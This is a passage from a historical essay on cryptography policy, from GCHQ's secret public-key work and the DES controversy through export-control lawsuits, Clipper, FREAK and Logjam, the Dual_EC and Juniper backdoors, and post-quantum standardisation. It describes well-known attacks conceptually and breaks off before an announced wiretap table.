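Very little seems to have come of the secret version, though outsiders can't be sure because Ellis declines to mention any application that wasn't already public. At the end of 1977 GCHQ was still only considering possible uses, and many people there worried about impostors. In the early 1980s the NSA staff who protected American government communications weren't convinced either. They thought public keys might be useful for sending ordinary keys to small groups of users, which is close to what every web browser now does with them.

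The published version spread through universities and companies, and other people improved it. *New Directions in Cryptography*, the paper Diffie and Hellman published in November 1976, also introduced the digital signature, for which Ellis claims no equivalent in his history. RSA can produce a signature if its steps are run in a different order. Bob, who alone knows the 11, turns the number 12 into 3. Anyone can then work out 3³⁵ mod 35, get 12, and conclude that it came from Bob. This partly solves the problem of impostors that bothered GCHQ. Ellis also admits that nobody in the closed community anticipated a family of public-key schemes that Hellman and Ralph Merkle, then a student, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack. These schemes turned out to be weak. Even the NSA eventually credited Diffie's ideas, in its tribute *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, with underpinning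 most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet.

Both groups had essentially the same mathematics, so the mathematics can't explain why only one version changed the world. Publication is the obvious explanation, but there are others. Computers were getting cheaper, and Diffie and Hellman wrote, in a passage Rogaway quotes, that cheap digital hardware had made good cryptography affordable for cash dispensers and computer terminals. There was also commercial demand from banks and software companies, which, unlike GCHQ's customers, had no couriers with diplomatic bags. And American academics could go to court under a constitution that protects speech, while GCHQ's staff had signed the Official Secrets Act.

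Even if GCHQ had published Cocks's method in 1973, it might have gone unused for years, until ordinary computers were fast enough to run it. So publication seems necessary for public use of a method, but probably not sufficient.

### The cipher with a secret strength

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American government's cipher for unclassified data, was developed partly in secret and partly in public. The work began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Without encryption, a thief could tap the wire, record the message that authorised a payment and replay it until the machine was empty. Don Coppersmith was on the team IBM formed to deal with this.

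The National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the federal government, wanted a single cipher for all unclassified government data. It asked the public for proposals in May 1973 and got few replies. It asked again in August 1974, and IBM submitted a cipher. The bureau had no cryptologists to match the NSA's, so it asked the NSA to help judge the entries. IBM's cipher won and became the standard in 1977.

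Outsiders suspected the NSA of shortening the key so that it could search through all the possibilities, and of planting a weakness that only it could use. To investigate, Senate staff interviewed people at the agencies and IBM and read over 200 pages of documents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) partly confirms the first suspicion. The committee found that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient", but stressed that IBM made all the decisions. An internal NSA history, declassified decades later, states more directly that the agency tried to get the key down from 64 bits to 48, and that the two sides compromised on 56. Searching every 56-bit key was 256 times easier than searching every 64-bit key, but 256 times harder than the search the NSA had wanted.

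Whether a 56-bit key was long enough depended on how fast computers would improve. At a workshop in 1976, officials from the bureau said that trying every key with their existing equipment would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought somebody could build a special machine for $10 million to $12 million that would do it in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the committee consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

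They may well have been right about those years. But the government kept renewing the standard, and in 1998 campaigners spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that found a DES key in under three days. Nobody outside the NSA knows whether the agency had built one much earlier.

#### The tables

The second suspicion concerned eight small tables in DES, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of DES is so regular that anyone could undo it with simple algebra, so its security depends on the tables. IBM published them but wouldn't say how it had chosen them. It told critics that the NSA had asked it to keep quiet about something sensitive that came up in testing. The National Bureau of Standards reported that mathematicians at one of its workshops listed the tables' "non-random structure" as a potential weakness.

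The structure was designed to defeat differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders didn't yet know about. Ciphers like DES mix in the key by flipping each bit of the message where the key has a 1. If one message has a 1 in a certain position and another has a 0, they still differ there afterward, because the key either flips both bits or leaves both alone. An attacker who gets two chosen messages encrypted therefore knows how they differ when they enter the tables, even without knowing the key.

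The attacker then needs a table that turns some input difference into one particular output difference unusually often. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs, so each of the 16 possible output differences should come up about twice. In the first DES table, one input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 pairs. The attacker can combine likely steps like this through the cipher's 16 rounds to predict how the two ciphertexts will differ, and each time the prediction comes true he learns something about the key.

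Coppersmith lists the rules IBM used to protect DES against differential cryptanalysis. In each table, of the 32 input pairs with a given difference, no more than 8 could produce the same output difference. Each table a difference passes through therefore cuts the attacker's chance of success to a quarter or less of what it was, leaving about one in a million after ten tables. IBM also wired the tables together so that a difference in one spreads quickly to others. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in the early 1990s, their best version against DES needed about 160 trillion chosen messages encrypted under the victim's key. The victim would presumably notice being made to encrypt that much text, which comes to over a million gigabytes.

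IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. Coppersmith says they decided to keep quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack works on many ciphers and publishing it would have ended the United States' lead over other countries. He had helped design the DES tables, so he is not a neutral witness. But anyone can check the published tables against his rules, and other researchers had already worked out several of those rules. Biham and Shamir record in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that he told them about IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before their book went to the publisher.

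DES users therefore benefited from the secret, since they were protected from an attack they had never heard of. But they could not tell that protection from sabotage, and the NSA's part in shortening the key gave them a decent reason to suspect sabotage. Users of other ciphers were worse off. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and from 1988 researchers broke successive versions of it with methods of this kind. Its designers might have avoided the weakness if IBM had published. The secrecy was useful to the NSA, which might be able to read messages encrypted with a foreign cipher if its weakness remained undiscovered by others.

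The secret also lasted about 16 years, much longer than GCHQ's lead with public keys. A likely reason is that few people outside the agencies were seriously trying to break ciphers in the 1970s. DES helped change that by giving academics a cipher worth attacking.

### Asking researchers to hold back

Until the 1970s, information about cryptography in the United States was largely the NSA's domain, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The agency lost its dominance within a few years, and people in and around it tried several ways to regain some of that dominance.

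In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional body in the field. He suggested that some of its members' publications and discussions might break the law on arms exports, which covered technical information as well as equipment. An institute official circulated the letter without comment. It reached the press, and reporters took it for a threat from the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the institute.

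The letter worried people anyway, and MIT held back copies of the RSA paper for several months while lawyers reviewed the matter. It then posted them to the thousands of *Scientific American* readers who had asked for one. At a conference at Cornell University in October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers were more confident of defending a professor than a student. The government prosecuted nobody. One of the papers presented at Cornell described the knapsack scheme, and Ellis cites that paper in his history, so the material Meyer was worried about did reach GCHQ.

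The committee also found that the government had not harassed researchers, directly or indirectly. But it said the rules were so vague that the uncertainty was bad for research. This seems fair, and it explains how one man's letter could lead two universities to consult their lawyers without anybody giving an order. On research funding, the committee found that the NSA hadn't put pressure on the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American academic research, but that some NSA officials had expressed concern about certain grants. The foundation had agreed to let the NSA help review proposals.

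That arrangement soon caused trouble. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it wouldn't fund part of his research because the NSA wanted to pay for it instead. Adleman didn't want the NSA's money if the agency could then stop him from publishing. The foundation agreed to fund him after newspapers reported the dispute. Officials also tried patent law, which lets the government forbid an inventor to discuss an invention. In 1978 they imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months when he and his university protested.

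#### The NSA's case

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, the month of Meyer's letter. He argued his case in public, which was unusual for the head of such a secretive agency. In a speech in early 1979, he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology could seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign communications and protect its own.

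His reasoning is stronger than his opponents sometimes acknowledged. The NSA can read some foreign messages because the ciphers protecting them are weak. If an academic publishes a way to break that kind of cipher, the foreign government may replace it, and the NSA loses a source that might have warned of an attack. A paper on how to build a better cipher can have the same effect. The public never finds out what it lost, and nobody can take the paper back. Soviet cryptographers published nothing, so the United States got nothing in return. Differential cryptanalysis shows that discoveries carrying these risks existed.

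Nobody outside the NSA could check how large the loss would be, so researchers had to take the agency's word for it, even though it had an interest in the answer. Foreign agencies could also find and exploit a weakness that the NSA kept to itself, and by the late 1970s American banks and companies had a lot to lose too.

Inman wanted a law. Instead, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group at the NSA's request. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought restraints on research were unnecessary and would do more harm than good.

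Some researchers sent in their papers and the NSA seldom objected, but many others never took part, and the scheme gradually lost importance. A case from 1989 shows why requests were a weak way to prevent publication. Merkle, who by then worked for Xerox, had written a paper describing some new ciphers. Xerox showed the paper to the NSA and agreed to its request not to publish. But copies had already gone out for comment, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner. The NSA had not asked him to keep the paper secret, and he posted it on the internet.

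### Export licences and the courts

Export controls had more force, because breaking them was a crime. The National Academies trace them to a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. During the Cold War the United States put encryption on its list of munitions, so a company that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Americans could use whatever they liked at home. From 1992 software companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which have 65,536 times fewer possible values than DES keys. Many companies didn't want to make and support two versions, so many Americans ended up with the weak one too. Some of the resulting security problems outlasted the rule by many years.

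The export rules also favoured some kinds of cryptography over others. According to Cryptolog, someone at a conference panel in 1992 asked how the government's proposed standard for digital signatures would get past these rules. The answer was that a method designed mainly for encryption would probably run into trouble with the State Department, whereas one for authentication had to satisfy only the more lenient Commerce Department. The proposed standard could sign messages but wasn't designed to encrypt them, while RSA could do both. Choosing it over RSA looks suspicious, but RSA's patent also offers a simpler explanation. A company held the American patent and hoped to make an enormous profit from it, and everyone on the panel knew that this had influenced the decision.

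#### Pretty Good Privacy

In 1991 the Senate considered a bill stating that communications companies should make sure the government could obtain the readable text of messages when the law allowed it. The statement never became law, but the bill made Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, hurry to finish an encryption program he had been writing for ordinary people. That June he gave the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), to friends who put it on the internet, and it soon spread to other countries.

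Customs officials began to investigate Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence. While a grand jury heard evidence, MIT's university press published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover books, so anyone abroad could buy a copy and scan it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or explaining why. Zimmermann had spent three years worrying and paying legal fees, but by then people all over the world were using PGP, and the publicity may have helped it spread.

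In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back. The department said that he could export it freely. When he then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department said that he needed a licence. The officials' reason was that a disk is ready to use, whereas somebody has to type or scan the contents of a book and correct the errors. But this distinction between books and software would have done little to keep the code from foreign intelligence agencies, which presumably had staff who could type it in.

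#### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it, and the department said he did. He sued in 1995. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone can speak. Bernstein argued that the licence was such a rule, because programmers use source code to explain their ideas to one another. The government replied that it cared about what the code did, whatever ideas it expressed, since source code, unlike an essay, can turn a computer into a cipher machine.

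A district judge agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and an appeal court did so in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence almost at will, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The court then withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. The appeal ruling never became binding precedent, although people often cite the case as having established that code is speech.

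Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. He lost in the lower court in 1998, when the judge decided that source code was mainly a functional device. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed this and held that the First Amendment protects source code. That ruling stands, but the judges did not strike down the export rules, and they accepted that national security might sometimes justify controls. They sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under the new regulations.

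Those regulations had appeared in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption products with keys of any length to most customers abroad after a single government review, and programmers like Bernstein could post source code on the internet with little more than an email telling the government where it was. Some controls remained, mainly on sales to foreign governments and to countries under embargo.

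### A good conference, from the NSA's point of view

The NSA employee who wrote about Cocks in Cryptolog was reporting on Eurocrypt '92, a conference in Hungary that more than 200 academic and industrial cryptographers attended. (The magazine gives the year as 1993, but the conference record, *Advances in Cryptology* (1992), gives the correct year.) He was writing for colleagues and didn't expect outsiders to read it, so he was rude. He considered three of the last four sessions worthless, called the theorists philosophers, and read something he found more interesting during a session on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else.

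He was also delighted to find no new ciphers and no new attacks on old ones, and wrote, "I really don't see how things could have been any better for our purposes." He hoped some absent researchers had stayed away because they had run out of ideas. He thought the scholarship was excellent but remarkably far from the NSA's interests.

Rogaway takes this as evidence that academic cryptography had become harmless to the powerful. He adds that the magazine ran until 1997 without mentioning academic cryptographers again. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is less troubled. In *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers*, he agrees that the theorists' progress was of no immediate interest to the NSA. But he points out that what is good for the NSA can differ from what is good for science, and that the theorists might reply that helping the agency wasn't their goal.

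The report is valuable as candid evidence of what one NSA employee hoped for, but his judgement of what mattered is less reliable. He described a talk by Mitsuru Matsui and a colleague at Mitsubishi, who had found a new way to break FEAL. Their attack on the six-round version needed only 100 known messages and 40 minutes. The NSA employee remarked that picking on FEAL had become popular and moved on. A year later Matsui published an attack on DES that developed the same idea, and in 1994 he used it to recover a DES key, the first time anyone had publicly done so. Zero-knowledge proofs also eventually found practical uses, including in some digital currencies. Academic work that looked harmless in 1992 might not stay harmless, and an expert in the audience couldn't tell which of it would.

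### What the papers leave open

Outsiders see only the papers an agency decides to release. The Senate's investigators wrote a classified study and published a four-page summary. Ellis left out whatever was still secret when he wrote.

Even a complete record of events may not show why the government loosened its export rules on cryptography. The appeal court ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, the White House announced looser rules that September, and they took effect in January 2000. The government may have feared losing in court, but software companies had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors, and by 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill that would have relaxed the rules anyway. The officials involved may not have known themselves which of these pressures mattered most.

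It is even harder to say what would have happened if Diffie and Hellman had agreed to keep quiet, but somebody else would probably have published the central idea before long, especially once companies were willing to pay for it. In 1974, Merkle, a student at Berkeley who did not yet know about their work, came up with his own way for strangers to agree on a key. Counting GCHQ's discoveries, at least three individuals or groups reached the idea within about six years. Differential cryptanalysis is a counterexample, since it stayed secret for 16 years, but far fewer outsiders had a reason to look for it.

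A delay might still have mattered. When the government proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, anyone who didn't want officials to hold a copy of their key could already download PGP. If public-key cryptography had reached the public in the late 1980s instead of the late 1970s, Clipper might have been the only strong encryption most people had been offered, and more of them might have accepted it.

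## Attacks on deliberately weakened cryptography

The Clipper chip faced competition from PGP and also had a flaw in its design. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, found the flaw in 1994 using a card the NSA had given him.

### Clipper's 16-bit checksum

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a chip that would let the government listen. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) writes that AT&T switched to the new chip and withdrew the original model. In return, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Denning and Smid wrote that the official aim was to provide strong security for communications while allowing authorised officials access.

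Clipper encrypted each call with a fresh 80-bit key. The sending chip also had to transmit an extra 128 bits, called the law enforcement access field, or the receiving chip would refuse to decrypt anything. The field contained:

- the sending chip's serial number (32 bits)
- a copy of the call's key, encrypted with a second key unique to that chip (80 bits)
- a checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine (16 bits).

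The chip then encrypted the whole field with a key that all Clipper chips shared. Police with a wiretap could undo this outer layer, read the serial number and take it to two federal agencies, each of which held half of that chip's unique key. With both halves, they could recover the key for the call.

The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the 80 bits really contained the key for the call. It could only test the checksum, which was 16 bits long, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that a user could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string instead of the real field. The other chip would work normally, but police who decrypted the field would find gibberish. Each guess took 38 milliseconds, so a search took 42 minutes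 on average. That is too long to wait for a phone call to connect, but tolerable for email or stored files. With 60 cards, the search would take less than 45 seconds.

The attack harmed only the wiretapper, since the users' messages stayed as secret as before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, emphasised this in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It said that government researchers had known a determined user could disable wiretap access, and had accepted this as a trade-off. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a different encryption device. This was probably true, but by saying it NIST came close to admitting that Clipper would catch only people who weren't trying to hide.

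A longer checksum would have stopped the random guessing, but Blaze thought it would require redesigning many of the components. Frankel and Yung attacked Clipper and several alternative escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*. *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* describes serious difficulties in a later British scheme, including the difficulty of replacing a compromised key.

Blaze came to think that Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, because it required special hardware while software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it. Few people used Clipper, and nobody is known to have stolen the escrowed keys, so the danger that most worried its opponents was never tested.

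### A machine to search for DES keys

DES had a key short enough to find by trying every possibility, but no access field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built the 1998 search machine and entered it in a contest run by the company RSA, which had encrypted a message and offered $10,000 to whoever recovered the key. Teams of up to 22,000 volunteers with over 50,000 processors had solved earlier rounds, according to O'Reilly, which published a book about the machine.

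The EFF's machine had over 37,000 search units, which together tested more than 92 billion keys a second, according to Cryptography Research's *DES Key Search Project*. It found the key on 15 July after 56 hours, which was slightly lucky because it had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys. A complete search would have taken nine days. Most of the budget of under $250,000 went on research and design, so a second machine would have been cheaper. In January 1999, EFF (1999) reported that the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers had together found another key in under 23 hours.

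The contest itself harmed nobody, but it showed that a modestly funded criminal group could read messages that banks were still protecting with DES. The EFF's machine could have tried every 40-bit export key in about 12 seconds.

### Export keys that outlived the export rules

When the United States relaxed its export rules in 2000, software companies no longer needed weak encryption, but much of it stayed in their products. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by choosing from a list of encryption methods. In the 1990s, designers had added "export-grade" methods to this list, which limited RSA keys to 512 bits. Modern browsers no longer requested these methods, but many servers still supported them.

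In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, discovered by Karthikeyan Bhargavan at the French institute INRIA and his colleagues. It works like this:

1. A browser asks a website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request to export-grade RSA.
3. The website sends a weak 512-bit key, with a valid signature.
4. The browser ought to reject a key it didn't ask for, but a bug makes it accept.
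5. The attacker, who has factored the weak key, can read and alter everything the two sides send.

Many servers kept the same weak key for days, so the attacker could factor it in advance. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost of factoring a key at $100. Vulners, a database of software flaws, lists the NSA's website among those that accepted weak keys.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see how many servers did so:

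| Servers accepting export-grade RSA | 3 March 2015 | 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Those with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| Those at the million most popular addresses | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The first figure fell fast because most of those servers seemed to belong to a few companies that deliver web pages for many sites, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). The others were slower, and the websites of the United States Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still on the list a week after the announcement. By March 2016 the share of trusted servers had fallen to 1.8 per cent.

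Two months after FREAK, an overlapping team announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman. This time the fault was in the protocol, the rules that browsers and servers follow. The server signs part of its message, but that part doesn't show whether the server chose the export-grade method, so the browser can't tell that someone has switched it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the top million were vulnerable. Over 92 per cent of those used one of two 512-bit primes. The team spent a week on the main computation for each prime, and could then break a connection in about 70 seconds. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) found the same weakness in 14.8 per cent of mail servers that offered encryption.

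A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016 and exploited an even older protocol, whose export version sent all but five bytes of the key unencrypted. A server that still supported this protocol could endanger modern connections if they used the same RSA key. About a quarter of popular sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable when the researchers announced the attack, and 15 per cent still were 25 days later.

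These percentages measure exposure to attack. There is no public evidence that anyone used FREAK or Logjam against real victims, though such an attack would have left few traces. Adrian blames the export rules, since the weak methods wouldn't have existed without them. But FREAK also depended on programmers' mistakes, and companies had 15 years to delete the old code. Adrian also points out that weak encryption isn't the same as a back door, because it has no secret key that only the government holds, although the next case involved something like one.

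### Dual_EC and the changed lock

Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys. These numbers usually come from a generator, which starts with a secret number called its state and uses it to produce a long series of outputs. Anyone who learns the state can predict the outputs and often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST standardised several generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC.

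Dual_EC uses two public constants. A simplified version with the remainders from the Diffie-Hellman example shows the problem:

1. The designer publishes 5 and 10 as the constants. She doesn't tell anyone that she got the 10 by working out 5³ mod 23.
2. A user's generator has the secret state 15. It outputs 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19.
3. It then calculates its next state, 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5.
4. The designer sees the 19 and works out 19³ mod 23 = 5. She now knows the state and can predict everything that follows.

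Because 10 is 5³, cubing the output gives her the same answer as the secret calculation. Anyone else has to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find the 3. The real generator uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders and drops 16 bits from each output, but the designer can recover those bits by trying at most 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept such a number, but said they weren't accusing anyone of doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Backdoor Only Possible Because Of NSA's Own 'Dual EC' Backdoor* overstates their finding when it describes this as uncovering a back door. Dual_EC was far slower than the alternatives, so many cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it.

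Some companies used Dual_EC, including RSA, which had run the DES contest. RSA put the generator in a popular software toolkit, and Tom's Hardware reports that the NSA paid it $10 million to do so. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had subverted the standard. NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC that month and withdrew it in 2014, about seven years after the 2007 warning. Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, later called the agency's continued support for it after 2007 regrettable. Nobody has published the secret number, however, so the strongest evidence is still indirect.

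#### Juniper

The American company Juniper Networks sold equipment that creates encrypted links between offices. From 2008 its software used Dual_EC with one of the NSA's constants replaced. Juniper claimed that this was safe, partly because the software passed the output through a second generator, but a programming error made the software skip that step. Anyone who knew the secret number behind Juniper's constant could therefore have read its customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it chose the constant.

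In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's code and replaced the constant, which Juniper discovered only in December 2015. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) shows how the change let the intruder decrypt traffic after only recording it. Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) emphasises how little the intruder had to alter, since the dangerous code was already there.

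Intelligence agencies call a back door that only they can use "NOBUS", for "nobody but us". ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) hypothesizes that Juniper's software contained such a back door, altered so that a different party held the key, and that an intruder then altered it again to fit their own key. Whether or not the original back door existed, the intruder didn't need to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which was supposed to keep out everyone but the designer, so it would have given no protection however hard it was to solve.

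The victims were presumably some of Juniper's customers, who included American government agencies, but nobody has said publicly whose traffic the intruder read.

### Wiretapping systems that served intruders

Many countries require telephone operators to build in a way for police to listen to calls. Operators can already hear the calls, so this doesn't require weakening a cipher.

Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson equipment with built-in interception functions, although Vodafone hadn't bought the program for managing legal wiretaps. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes how, around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software that switched these functions on. The software copied the calls of about 100 people to prepaid mobile phones. The targets included the prime minister, senior ministers and the mayor of Athens. Without the management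 program, which would normally have recorded any wiretaps, staff saw no sign of them. The operation was discovered in early 2005, after an update to the intruders' software accidentally disrupted text messages. Vodafone then removed the software before the authorities could trace the people using it.

In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several telephone companies. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine. That November the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, said jointly that the hackers had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. A foreign spy service could use such information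 to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December CISA advised senior officials to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

The Athens case is the clearer of the two because the intruders used the interception functions to listen to calls. The American statement doesn't establish that the hackers used police equipment to monitor new targets, and they might have stolen most of the call records from networks that had no such equipment.

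### Can exceptional access be confined?

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson and 13 other researchers, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and Green, argued from cases like these that a government can't ensure that only it will use exceptional access. Stored keys would be an irresistible target, and keeping them would mean giving up forward secrecy. The access system would also complicate software that programmers already struggle to secure. If one government could demand access, so could others, and companies would have to decide which to obey.

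Salt Typhoon came to light nine years later, which supports their warning. A list of failures can show that the danger is real, but it can't prove that every possible design will fail. Computer Weekly's *Privacy, power, and encryption* makes the stronger claim that such vulnerabilities cannot be confined to lawful users. *Keys Under Doormats* is more careful in one respect, because it asks governments to produce a specific design that outsiders can examine.

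In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ sketched a way to give police access to encrypted conversations. A messaging company would secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant, and the suspect's app would hide this. The company would store no copies of keys and wouldn't alter the cipher. William Barr, the American attorney general, argued more generally in 2019 that all software carries some risk, so the question is whether lawful access adds materially to it.

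Barr's question is reasonable. As the Diffie-Hellman example showed, a company that runs the directory of public keys can already deceive users who don't compare codes, so for those users the GCHQ proposal adds less risk than it might seem to. But WhatsApp and Apple have since introduced automatic checks on their directories, which the companies would have to defeat. The app on everyone's phone would also have to be able to hide a listener, and anyone who took over the company's system for handling police orders could use that ability. Once that system exists, adding one more person to the list of targets takes very little effort, so the limit on surveillance would come from the law and the company's honesty.

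In 2018, the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a firmer limit, under which police could unlock a phone only after physically holding it for a set period, and doing so would leave signs of tampering. Remote intruders couldn't use this, and neither could a government that wanted to read a million phones at once. It might still fail because of a hardware flaw, and it would help any police force that seizes phones, including those that arrest protesters. But it answers the objection about mass surveillance better than escrow does.

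#### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a biased sample. An access system that has worked for 20 years without a breach doesn't get reported, and neither does a breach that nobody notices. The Greek intruders might have gone on listening for years if their update had worked.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, is the best counterexample to the claim that the owner of a backdoor always loses control of it. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company, which sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world for decades. Several friendly intelligence services also learned to read messages encrypted by the machines, but no public evidence shows that a hostile one did. The CIA controlled the company and could keep the design secret, which would be harder with a phone app that millions of people can examine.

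So nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. They show that designers' promises about who could get in were unreliable, and that governments that wanted access often failed to protect their own officials from the consequences.

### Setting standards after Dual_EC

Outside experts who reviewed NIST's procedures in 2014 told it to hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA. NIST had already chosen AES through an open competition, and in 2016 it took a similar approach when it invited proposals for public-key methods that could withstand a quantum computer. It accepted 69 proposals from teams around the world and let anyone try to break them.

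Several proposals failed, some of them late in the process. In 2022, Ward Beullens broke a version of Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which NIST had kept under consideration after five years of public study. Their program took about an hour on an ordinary processor. If NIST had chosen SIKE in private, users might have learned of the weakness only after SIKE was widely used.

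NIST instead chose the key-exchange method Kyber and published it in August 2024 as ML-KEM. Kyber has no fixed constants like those in Dual_EC, because each user generates the corresponding numbers afresh by a public procedure. This makes the same kind of back door very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an attack that an agency has found and kept secret, as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis.

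The later dispute is over how to guard against that possibility. A hybrid combines ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in a similar hybrid in 2019, so the older method still protected the traffic when SIKE was broken. The NSA says in its guidance for systems that handle national security information that it has confidence in ML-KEM and won't require hybrids. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the rules for secure web connections, took up a draft that would allow ML-KEM on its own.

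Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over Snuffle 30 years earlier, objected repeatedly and appealed against the decision to adopt the draft. He argued that removing the second layer saves very little and could be disastrous, and that the NSA's record is a reason to distrust its preference. He had a stake because he had helped design some of Kyber's rivals, but his point about SIKE doesn't depend on that. Supporters replied that a single method is simpler, that complexity causes its own failures (as FREAK did), and that the older layer becomes useless once somebody builds a large quantum computer. The draft also left hybrids available. French and German security agencies recommend them.

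Major browsers already use hybrids by default, so the draft might change little for ordinary web users. The NSA's influence comes mainly through companies that sell to the American government. If those companies support only the version without a second layer, which the NSA will accept, their other customers may get it too, as happened with 40-bit software in the 1990s.

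## Interception records and what states can read today

Most people who use strong encryption today did not choose to. Google reported in October 2025 that 95 to 99 per cent of page visits in its Chrome browser went over encrypted connections, compared with 30 to 45 per cent in 2015. These connections hide a page's contents from anyone on the network between the visitor and the website, but the website's operator can still read whatever visitors send.

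End-to-end encryption spread just as fast in messaging. Apple's iMessage has had it since 2011. WhatsApp finished giving it to its roughly one billion users in April 2016, and its owner, Meta, said in 2025 that more than three billion people used the app every month. Meta began to make end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Facebook Messenger in December 2023. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people these apps cover in total, because many people use several of them, but it must be in the billions.

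An agency that tapped a cable could once read much of the traffic at almost no extra cost per person. Now it mostly collects ciphertext. It is harder to say how much this has hindered the police and intelligence agencies, because they have other sources of information and don't publish most of what they do.

### What the American wiretap counts include

The best public figures come from the United States, where judges and prosecutors have to report the wiretaps they use in criminal cases. The latest are in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The table adds federal and state cases together and compares them with earlier figures from the same office, The Washington Times (2016) and the Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre that was sceptical of the FBI's complaints.

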